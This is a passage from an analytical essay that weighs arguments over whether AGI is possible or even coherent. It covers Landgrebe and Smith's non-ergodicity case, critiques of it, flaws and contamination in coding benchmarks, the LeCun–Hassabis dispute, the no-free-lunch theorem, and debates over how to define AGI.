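3. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so their past behaviour is not an adequate sample of what they will do next.
4. Nobody can therefore obtain an adequate model of such a system, meaning one that is accurate enough for the task at hand.
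5. An AGI would need an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A nuclear reactor in normal operation is a logic system, however complicated it is, but becomes a complex system if it gets out of control. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features by which they recognise complexity. The system's parts and boundaries change over time. Different parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down. What counts as part of the system depends on its surroundings, small differences at the start grow into large ones, and the system is non-ergodic.

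Non-ergodicity does most of the work in the 2026 paper. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. If someone measures a changing quantity *X* at regular intervals and gets the values $X_1$, $X_2$ and so on, this means

$$\frac{X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_n}{n} \longrightarrow E[X] \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows}.$$

The fraction is the average of *X* over a single history, and *E*[*X*] is the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water in perfect equilibrium. Over time a molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so tracking one molecule for long enough gives the same information as a snapshot of them all. This is no longer true if somebody heats or shakes the bottle.

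They borrow a second example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two multipliers is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But someone who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what they had. That is a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round, since the square root of 0.9 is roughly 0.949. For players who start with $100, it works out like this:

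| Rounds | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of a player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | about $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average. With more rounds, the share of players ahead shrinks towards zero. Anyone who used the group's average to decide whether to play would badly misjudge their own prospects.

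The example explains non-ergodicity well but doesn't help the argument much, because the gamble is non-ergodic and yet very easy to model. The description above is a complete model of it, and a computer that watched a few hundred rounds could work out the two multipliers and the odds. Landgrebe and Smith see the difficulty and add that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack recurrent patterns. In that case, a system would be impossible to model because it lacks such patterns, not because it is non-ergodic, and they would have to show that human behaviour lacks recurrent patterns.

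### From non-ergodicity to machine learning

The link to AI goes through the way developers train models. Training adjusts a model *f* to make its average error on *n* examples as small as possible:

$$\text{average error} = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}.$$

Here each *x* is an input, the matching *y* is the right output, and the function $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. A low average error on the examples is good evidence of a low error on new cases if the new cases come from the same source. A difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is later used on is called a distribution shift. For instance, a spam filter gets worse when spammers change their methods. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so there will always be a shift, and good results in training never guarantee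 good results later.

This argument conflates non-ergodicity, which means that one history may be unrepresentative of the others, with distribution shift, which means that the future differs from the past. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and then tosses that coin forever. The process is non-ergodic because half of all tosses across many such people are heads, but no single person's long-run average is near half. Yet the coins never change, so after a few dozen tosses anyone can tell which coin it is and predict the next toss with 90% accuracy. The formal definition of ergodicity that Landgrebe and Smith quote begins with systems whose probabilities stay the same over time.

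Distribution shift is a real problem whatever its cause, and theory offers no guarantee against it. But the lack of a guarantee does not make failure certain. People who start a new job or move to a new country have no guarantee either, and they usually manage.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. It's hard to see how that could be literally true, since evolution and a long childhood have prepared every adult's brain. A person would have no basis for responding to a situation that had nothing in common with earlier ones. Any similarity would be a pattern of some kind, and Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why only a brain could find it. They can't answer that the mind is more than physical, because they call their position a version of strict materialism.

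### Could anyone obtain the right model?

Mathematicians proved around 1989 that a neural network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Defenders of AGI sometimes cite these results, known as the universal approximation theorems, to argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to actions, some network can reproduce it.

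Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems prove only that suitable settings for the network exist, not that training will find them. They add that the theorems concern a fixed function on a bounded domain, whereas the world is open-ended and keeps changing. The first point is correct, and the theorems certainly don't show that AGI is achievable. The point about change is weaker than it looks, because a function's input can include everything that has happened so far. If a user invents a word and explains it, an LLM can then use the word correctly without any change to its settings, because the explanation is now part of its input.

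The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle supports a deeper objection. The original Church-Turing thesis says that a computer can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version, on which a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is a finite physical system. According to quantum mechanics, a closed system evolves over a time *t* by the operator

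$$U(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar},$$

where *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the energy of the system's parts and how they interact. So a computer could in principle simulate a brain, and with it whatever intelligence the brain has.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They say that a simulation would need the Hamiltonian and the starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy, and that nobody could measure all of this. They also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

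The answer about measurement is convincing within its limits, since nobody will build an AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. The answer about a single history is unconvincing, because every human being is also a single history of a non-ergodic system, and nobody has to predict an open environment to count as intelligent. A working simulation of one ordinary person, connected to a keyboard, would do everything that Landgrebe and Smith say a machine can't do.

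Their answers also change their claim. They now write that simulation in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university, had already raised this point about the first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* The book says that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons that hold a priori, and it compares this with the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. He finds an argument that no *known* type of mathematics can model a complex system, which is a statement about what mathematicians can do at present.

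To get from there to "never", the book argues that an adequate model would take a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who it says ruled this out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and adds that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith have since replied that mathematics can describe only regularities, and that this limit probably comes from human biology. Their 2026 paper adds that optimisation algorithms won't help people overcome it. All this may be true, but it is a forecast about what people and their tools will discover. Even a well-founded forecast is not a theorem, so "mathematically impossible" is the wrong term.

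### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

Being unable to model the brain would make AGI impossible only if AGI required such a model. One of the book's premises is that emulating the human neurocognitive system in software is the only way to engineer a technology with human-level intelligence. Rapaport replies with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He also compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder can be long enough.

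He distinguishes simulation, in which one system gives the same outputs as another for the same inputs, from emulation, in which it also goes through the same steps. A pocket calculator simulates a person doing long division on paper but doesn't emulate them. Most definitions of AGI are based on results, so meeting them requires simulation at most. Even under Landgrebe and Smith's own definition, an AI can qualify by coping with the problems of the human environment about as well as people do, whatever method it uses.

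Rapaport also doubts that the model has to be very good. The book holds self-driving cars to the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers don't meet that standard, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. The book also counts it as a failure when a machine misses a pun or gives a routine answer to an urgent cry for help, but people under pressure do both. Rapaport thinks a model may even need to leave things out. A mind that tried to take in everything would be unable to act, just as a balloonist who tried to keep track of every atom in the balloon would never get anywhere.

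Landgrebe and Smith have answered that their argument does not depend on perfection. They say nobody understands how a foraging parrot deals with a situation it has never met, so nobody has any idea how to reproduce its intelligence *at any level of exactness*. This is a better argument than the one Rapaport attacked, but it assumes that engineers must understand an ability before they can build something that has it. LLMs are a clear counterexample. Linguists had never managed to write down how people produce sensible paragraphs, but networks that engineers trained to predict text began to produce them. Researchers are still trying to find out how the networks do it.

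Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, distinguishes between emulating a particular system and emulating the general behavior of its kind. Meteorologists can model how hurricanes in general behave, even though nobody can build a model that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. Simon argues that the book may similarly show that nobody can copy a particular person, which matters to people who hope to upload their minds. But an AGI would only need human-level intelligence, so it wouldn't have to be a copy of any particular person.

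Landgrebe and Smith could also argue from the environment, since an AGI would have to deal with other complex systems, such as storms, markets and people. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, sets this out as a separate argument: computers can't adequately model such systems, people cope with them, a computer could cope only by modelling them adequately, and so the brain is not a computer. He objects that "cope" has to mean the same thing throughout. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model, then people don't cope, since they can't predict where a hurricane will go or when a market will crash. If it means getting by with rough and often mistaken guesses, a computer can do that too, and Simon notes that computer models are arguably the best tools anyone has for dealing with hurricanes. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument as he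 states it is flawed, but said it wasn't theirs.

Simon also doubts the claim that computers cannot be complex systems. During training, a neural network's parameters keep changing, and small differences can lead it to different solutions. It can also get stuck in one region of possible settings and never explore the rest, which makes the process non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a program's output can resemble that of a complex system in some respects without the program being one. The distinction is fair, but to pass a test of ability, a program only needs to produce output that is similar in the relevant respects.

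### What the argument would already have ruled out

The 2019 paper makes it possible to check the argument against events, because it applies the same reasoning to a definite ability. Landgrebe and Smith took open-ended dialogue to be a necessary condition of AGI, and named three "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine for it:

- Dialogue doesn't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. In particular, what someone says next depends on much more than the previous remark.
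- Conversations vary so much that nobody could ever collect enough of them to train a machine.
- Much of what people mean is implicit, so the words alone aren't enough to learn from.

Landgrebe and Smith, who had assistants like Siri and Alexa in mind at the time, wrote that nothing close to the emulation of dialogue had been achieved. They expected chatbots to be useful only in "highly restricted contexts". They wrote that to justify calling a chat program an AGI, its makers would have to show that it can talk about an open-ended variety of topics without users having to make special efforts because it is a machine.

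Today's chatbots come close to meeting this standard, and many people would say they do meet it. Each of the obstacles turned out to be easier to overcome than it looked. LLMs take account of thousands of words of earlier conversation, so they can handle dependence on the distant past. Developers collected only a tiny fraction of all possible conversations, but the models can continue new ones because conversations share patterns. Much of what people leave implicit in one text is explicit in others.

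Landgrebe and Smith don't accept that this refutes them. After ChatGPT appeared, they answered that such models understand and know nothing, and only compute the most likely continuation of a text. But this is Searle's point, and they had set out to prove something stronger about behaviour. They also say that chatbots can't sustain a conversation that meets people's more demanding psychological needs, or put down a heckler with a witty reply. Anyone can test these claims about behaviour, but they are much narrower than the 2019 claim.

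In the 2026 paper they describe LLMs as partial models of a complex system, good for things like "mostly correct syntax". Allowing for partial models is sensible, but it undermines the impossibility argument. Non-ergodicity can't rule out every useful model of human behaviour, because LLMs would then not work as well as they do. If it rules out only complete models, partial ones may keep improving, and their limits have to be found by testing because the mathematics doesn't establish them.

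### The case against benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the benchmarks are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. A model has to change the code to pass tests it can't see. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, when the best scores had reached about 80%.

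OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit behind this decision. The company selected 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the problem description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

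These flaws mostly make models look worse than they are, because the tests reject correct answers. The percentage applies only to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them, and nobody audited the rest in the same way. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

The audit's other finding supports Landgrebe and Smith's argument more. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, so this material must have been in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible from the description. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail the solution needed from the project's release notes. This kind of contamination inflates scores by an unknown amount.

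Landgrebe and Smith then compare these scores with those on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor designed to reduce contamination, where leading models at first scored about 23%. They admit that some of the gap is due to the harder tasks. But the figure was out of date when they used it in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published that July, scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score isn't a clean measure of ability either. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

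Landgrebe and Smith also point out that some commercial models could guess incorrect answer options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. AI models that grade other models' answers tend to rate long ones higher. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

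Their thesis is that no machine will ever be an AGI, but they write that it would be "a mistake to conclude that the benchmark evidence vindicates our impossibility thesis", because the faults are in particular tests. The audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence without providing evidence against it. They even note that LLMs are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output.

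### A prediction about novelty

In the paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail if evaluators keep writing new tests, hold them back from training and prevent developers from optimising for them. They argue that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes.) Taken literally, this claim is false, because almost any long message that a user types is absent from the training data, and models handle such messages all the time.

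Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean material that is new in some deeper way. The results of 2026 count against this version too, since Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games and AI systems have proved conjectures whose proofs couldn't have been in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the games resemble other games and that the proofs combine known techniques, but human mathematicians also combine known techniques. If every success is taken to show that the task wasn't really new, the prediction can't fail, and we can't learn from it what machines will be able to do. They would need to say in advance how different from the training data a task has to be, and then show that people can do tasks that different.

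The worry still has some merit. Landgrebe and Smith blame high error rates in AI-written code on models' failure to account for how a whole software system fits together, and they cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example. A model can do very well on a test and then fail in a setting that the test left out, so there is good reason to try a system under realistic conditions before relying on it. But the same models have improved quickly on both new and old material.

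The second edition of the book adds a claim that recalls Dreyfus. Practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, and Landgrebe and Smith say that no relevant training data for it "could ever be made available". People don't write down how they keep their balance or catch a falling glass, but a robot can record what its cameras and joints register while it tries something, and learn from whether the attempt worked. Collecting such data is slower and more expensive than copying text from the internet, which may well hold back robots more than chatbots. The size of this practical obstacle depends on how cheaply engineers can let machines practise.

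## The view that general intelligence is not a real thing

Landgrebe and Smith think that no machine will ever match human intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks that machines will surpass it, but he still rejects the idea of AGI because he objects to the word "general". A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", and remarks that this would meet most people's definition of AGI.

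Yann LeCun has rejected the idea of general intelligence for years. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* describes an old Twitter thread in which he denied that general intelligence exists but called human-level AI a useful goal. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialised. His group at Meta preferred the term "Advanced Machine Intelligence". By July 2026 he was saying that "the G in AGI is nonsense".

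### LeCun and Hassabis

The best-known exchange on the subject began in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people use the term for human-level intelligence, and that humans only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people can't play as well as machines because they don't have enough memory to search the huge tree of moves and replies. Machines beat them easily, yet robots still can't do what any cat can do.

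Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But in theory, he wrote, a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks this is roughly true of both brains and large AI models. He also found it amazing that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, could have invented chess, science and the 747. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

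LeCun gives his fullest answer in a paper with three colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. They take Hassabis to mean by general intelligence the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They argue that people have neither ability, because human memory, time and attention are finite. People can therefore handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems", and they don't notice the rest because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

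The arithmetic supports them. An eight-by-eight grid of squares, each black or white, can form 2<sup>64</sup> different pictures, or about 18 billion billion. Suppose each way of sorting these pictures into two groups is a different task. Nearly all of these tasks follow no rule, so mastering one of them means memorising the right group for every picture. That would take about 2.3 million terabytes, far more than a brain with some 100 trillion connections could plausibly store.

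But nobody wants to sort pictures at random, and people lose nothing by being unable to learn it. Most of the problems outside the "tiny sliver" are like this. Some gaps in human ability do matter, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right that machines could usefully fill them, but we learn very little about how many of those gaps there are by counting all possible problems.

Hassabis's theoretical standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. An old laptop can also run any program, including one that learns, if it has unlimited time and memory. So this kind of generality doesn't distinguish a person from a laptop that only plays chess.

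Hassabis's remark about hunter-gatherers is a better argument. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt extremely well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". But people did not evolve to land aeroplanes or prove theorems about infinite sets. If that range includes these tasks, it is so wide that "specialised" means much the same as what other people mean by "general". If it doesn't, people can adapt to tasks they did not evolve for, as Hassabis said.

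Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess, only good compared with other humans. That may be true, but "fast" and "tall" also depend on a comparison, and people use them without difficulty.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

LeCun and his colleagues have a mathematical argument too, based on a result that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It is called the no-free-lunch theorem, and a small example shows how it works. A forecaster sees whether each of two days was wet or dry and has to predict the third. One forecaster always predicts the same weather as on day 2, and another always predicts the opposite. There are eight possible histories:

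| Days 1 and 2 | Day 3 | "Same as day 2" | "Opposite of day 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet, wet | wet | right | wrong |
| wet, wet | dry | wrong | right |
| wet, dry | wet | wrong | right |
| wet, dry | dry | right | wrong |
| dry, wet | wet | right | wrong |
| dry, wet | dry | wrong | right |
| dry, dry | wet | wrong | right |
| dry, dry | dry | right | wrong |

Each forecaster is right four times out of eight. A cleverer rule would do no better, because whatever happened on the first two days, one history continues with a wet day and one with a dry day. In general, if *F* is the set of all possible patterns and the error counts only cases the learner hasn't seen, then

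$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \text{error}(L, f) \ \text{ is the same for every learner } L.$$

The average gives all eight histories equal weight, as if a coin toss decided each day's weather. Real weather tends to persist. If the next day is like the last one 70% of the time, the first forecaster is right 70% of the time and the second 30%. The theorem is still true, but it no longer describes the forecasters' situation.

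Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system could be good at everything computable. They add that if a system spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each would get almost none. Both points are correct, and they refute any claim to have a machine that learns every possible pattern equally well, but hardly anyone makes that claim.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem may not restrict machine learning in practice, because the problems people care about share a lot of structure that neural networks are well suited to. The paper measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A million alternating ones and zeros have a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than the string itself, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened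 by more than ten digits. But such patternless data are extremely rare in practice, so a learner that prefers simple explanations can do well on a very wide range of real problems. Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia theorem was similar.

Even the most ambitious definition of intelligence escapes the theorem. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

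$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected performance in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. If one environment needs a program ten bits longer than another, it counts only about a thousandth as much. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible because it covers every computable environment. But it gives simpler environments more weight, unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, which weights all environments equally, so an agent can score better than others by being good at the simpler ones. A different problem with the definition is that no program can calculate $K$ in every case, so nobody can work out an exact score.

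The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds laundry. Training one system on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did so well because its designers concentrated on a single problem. But Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Its user would then have a single system that folds both proteins and laundry. The argument is therefore about how to build a broad system, and doesn't show that building one is impossible.

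### Does "general" have to mean "everything"?

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of AGI to describe something possible, to be consistent and to allow measurement. They argue that every popular definition fails. In their view, a definition that covers every task describes something impossible, and one that covers fewer is inconsistent because it isn't general. They reject OpenAI's definition because "most economically valuable work" covers only some of the things a system could do.

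In ordinary use, "general" means broad, not unlimited. A general store doesn't stock everything, and a general practitioner refers patients who need an operation to a surgeon. They are called general because they cover much more than a shoe shop or a heart specialist does. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmark, has said that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". That fits the ordinary meaning of the word, though Goldfeder and colleagues call it a contradiction in terms.

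Their replacement for AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Learning speed is sensible to measure, but they leave "useful" undefined, and the average speed depends on which skills are included. So the new term has much the same gap as the old one. It also sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI, which only require a system to match people or to outperform them at most things.

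*The Relativity of AGI* tries to say exactly what is missing. In its notation, the claim that a system *A* is an AGI has the form

$$\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B).$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is a set of tasks, $\mu$ says how much weight each task gets, $\Pi$ is the method of scoring, and *B* is a budget of computing power, memory, time and so on. To qualify, a system must meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning quickly within a task, combining skills, and knowing how likely it is to succeed. Breadth, for example, means reaching a pass mark $\theta$ on all but a small share $\delta$ of the tasks:

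$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The same system can pass with one choice of tasks and fail with another, so the paper treats "*A* is an AGI" as undefined rather than false when these details are missing. It calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors" for the same reason.

Asking people what they mean by AGI is reasonable, but it doesn't refute AGI. Words like "healthy" and "strong" also depend on a standard. A doctor who calls a seventy-year-old healthy means healthy for that age, and a strong rock climber may be a poor weightlifter. People seldom spell out the standard because listeners can usually guess it. With AGI, listeners guess differently, so the speaker has to state it. For example, a prediction that a system will do 95% of a published list of office tasks as well as an experienced employee, at no more than the employee's wage,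 is specific enough to be proved wrong.

OpenAI's definition already supplies part of this. The tasks are paid work, the rough weights are what people pay for each kind of work, and the pass mark is the performance of human workers. The definition doesn't set a budget, which matters because a machine that did a bookkeeper's job slightly better for a thousand times the salary would change very little. The weights would also change once machines made some kinds of work cheap, so the definition needs to specify the date at which pay is measured.

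The paper's stronger results are less convincing. According to its abstract, "arbitrarily small perturbations" of the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. Suppose the standard lets a system fail on 5% of tasks and the system fails on 2%. A critic would have to move about 3% of the total weight to a task the system can't do before the system fell below the standard. The theorem assumes a shift larger than the permitted failure rate, so it doesn't support the claim about arbitrarily small ones.

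Another argument is that, by Rice's theorem, a relative of Turing's halting theorem, no program can decide for every possible system whether it is an AGI. The stated consequence is that an AI could not keep improving itself if each step required it to certify that its successor was an AGI. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, whereas the paper's own definition sets a resource limit. Anyone can test a program by running it with a time limit on a finite list of tasks. Self-improvement also doesn't depend on such certificates, since an AI could build better successors by testing them.

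### Whom the vagueness serves

Other critics focus less on whether the term can be defined than on who benefits from leaving it undefined. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They say the term also helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting billions in private investment and public money. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they say that definitions vary mainly to suit whoever offers them. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company has spent heavily on AGI, has said he doesn't have a "one-sentence, pithy definition".

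The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wrote in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concerns about data centres' effect on the climate by saying that people aren't set up to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of doing so. The institute points out that people who promised technical fixes in the past had to show how the technology would solve the problem, while those who promise AGI can skip that step because nobody has said what AGI is.

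This is a fair criticism of Schmidt's argument, and Altman's and Brockman's remarks about AGI show how convenient a vague term can be for a company. Some of the other evidence is weaker. Hanna and Bender also cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for suggesting that AI could help solve traffic problems and homelessness, but he was talking about AI, not AGI. Companies may well have exploited the vagueness of the term without creating it, since it was already vague when Goertzel and his colleagues adopted it, long before there was much money in AGI. People who study human intelligence can't agree on a definition either.

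Both pieces also make claims about what machines can do. Hanna and Bender describe a chatbot as a program that is good at one thing, predicting words from other words. AI Now endorses the view that AI can't create anything and can only reflect, compress and remix what people have already made. These claims don't follow from the vagueness of "AGI", and they have held up much worse than the criticism that the term is vague. Predicting words is only the first stage of training and doesn't limit what a model can do afterwards. In 2025 AI Now dismissed the FrontierMath benchmark as a test of narrow, closed-ended questions. AI systems have since proved open conjectures, so even if they only remix existing work, they can produce original mathematics.

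Better machines don't make the criticism of the word obsolete either. A company with a very capable model can still use "AGI" to avoid saying what the model will do, for whom and at what cost. Hanna and Bender suggest asking anyone who talks about the promise or threat of AGI which social or political problems they want to paper over. That is a good question, but the answer doesn't settle whether the promise or the threat is real, because a claim can serve the speaker's interests and still be true.

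### Clear cases

A vague word can still have clear cases. No exact height makes a person tall, but someone two metres tall is tall. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly not an AGI, and a machine that could do every office job better and more cheaply than the best people would clearly be one under almost any performance-based definition. Today's best models lie somewhere in between, so people who agree about what these models can do still disagree about whether to call them AGI.

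In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept much of LeCun's criticism but keep the concept of general intelligence. They define it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. In their view, it comes in degrees and has so many dimensions that any single score would be arbitrary. One formula might give a system 3.56, and an equally plausible formula might give it a very different score. They also think it is anthropocentric to use human abilities as the standard. But they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

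If one system does better than another on every task, it comes out ahead however anyone weights the tasks. The weights matter when each is better at some tasks, as is the case with people and current AI models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to stay uneven in this way, combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They warn that neither a silly mistake nor a high score on an IQ test shows whether a system has general intelligence. Doing well on such tests may go together with wider abilities in humans, but it need not in a machine.

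For most practical purposes, the name doesn't matter much. A machine that could do most paid work would affect wages, companies and armies in the same way whether people called it an AGI, an adaptable specialist or a big computer program. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that AI "does not need to be general to still be groundbreaking and powerful". LeCun's reassurance about such machines doesn't depend on the name either. He said on the podcast that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different things. Even if there is no such thing as general intelligence, the dangers of a very capable machine depend on whether he is right about what it will try to do.

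## The view that AGI is possible but not with present methods

Apart from his objection to the word "general", LeCun thinks that LLMs are the wrong way to build a machine as capable as a person. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, agrees. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that LLMs will probably never bring about the revolution their developers promised, but that AGI could. Chollet also thinks that larger language models won't be enough by themselves, though he has been more impressed by recent systems than Marcus or LeCun have.

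### What language models may be missing

LeCun often compares an LLM with a small child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. A large LLM trains on about the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Yet a teenager can learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice, and nobody has taught a machine to drive that quickly.

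Counting bytes exaggerates what the child receives, since what the eye sees changes little from one moment to the next. But people do learn many things from far fewer examples than LLMs need. It is less clear how much this matters, since developers only have to train a model once and can then make as many copies as they like. A model that learned slowly in training can also pick things up quickly afterwards, as Astra did with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Needing many examples is a more serious problem in fields with little data.

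Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills, not how many it already has. In a 2025 talk, he said that developers had scaled up their basic language models about 50,000-fold, while scores on the first ARC test had risen only from zero to around 10%. Models that reason at length before they answer did much better. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough, though he said that o3 wasn't AGI. His company, Ndea, combines neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains the examples it has seen. Although he thinks AGI requires a different method, he expects it around 2030.

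LeCun puts more weight on the physical world. The robotics chapter of *Future of AI Research* (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, similarly argues that writers leave out the everyday knowledge they expect readers to share, and that an agent can get it only by interacting with the world. LeCun's alternative is a "world model", which learns from video to predict what will happen next. Its predictions are abstract, so it can ignore details like the movement of every leaf. In 2025 his group at Meta trained such a model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up objects in unfamiliar rooms. He has since left Meta to found a company that builds world models.

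That result is promising, but picking up a cup is far from AGI. Developers could also combine a world model with an LLM, so even if LeCun is right that text isn't enough, he could be wrong to expect something else to replace the LLM.

Another weakness is that an LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the model doesn't improve with experience as a new employee would. Continual learning is among the abilities that the AAAI researchers found missing, according to The Decoder, along with long-term planning and a structured memory of past events. Models can write notes to themselves, but these work less well for skills than for facts, such as a client's dislike of phone calls. Developers partly make up for this by releasing new models every few months, but a company that wants a model to learn its own way of working may still be disappointed.

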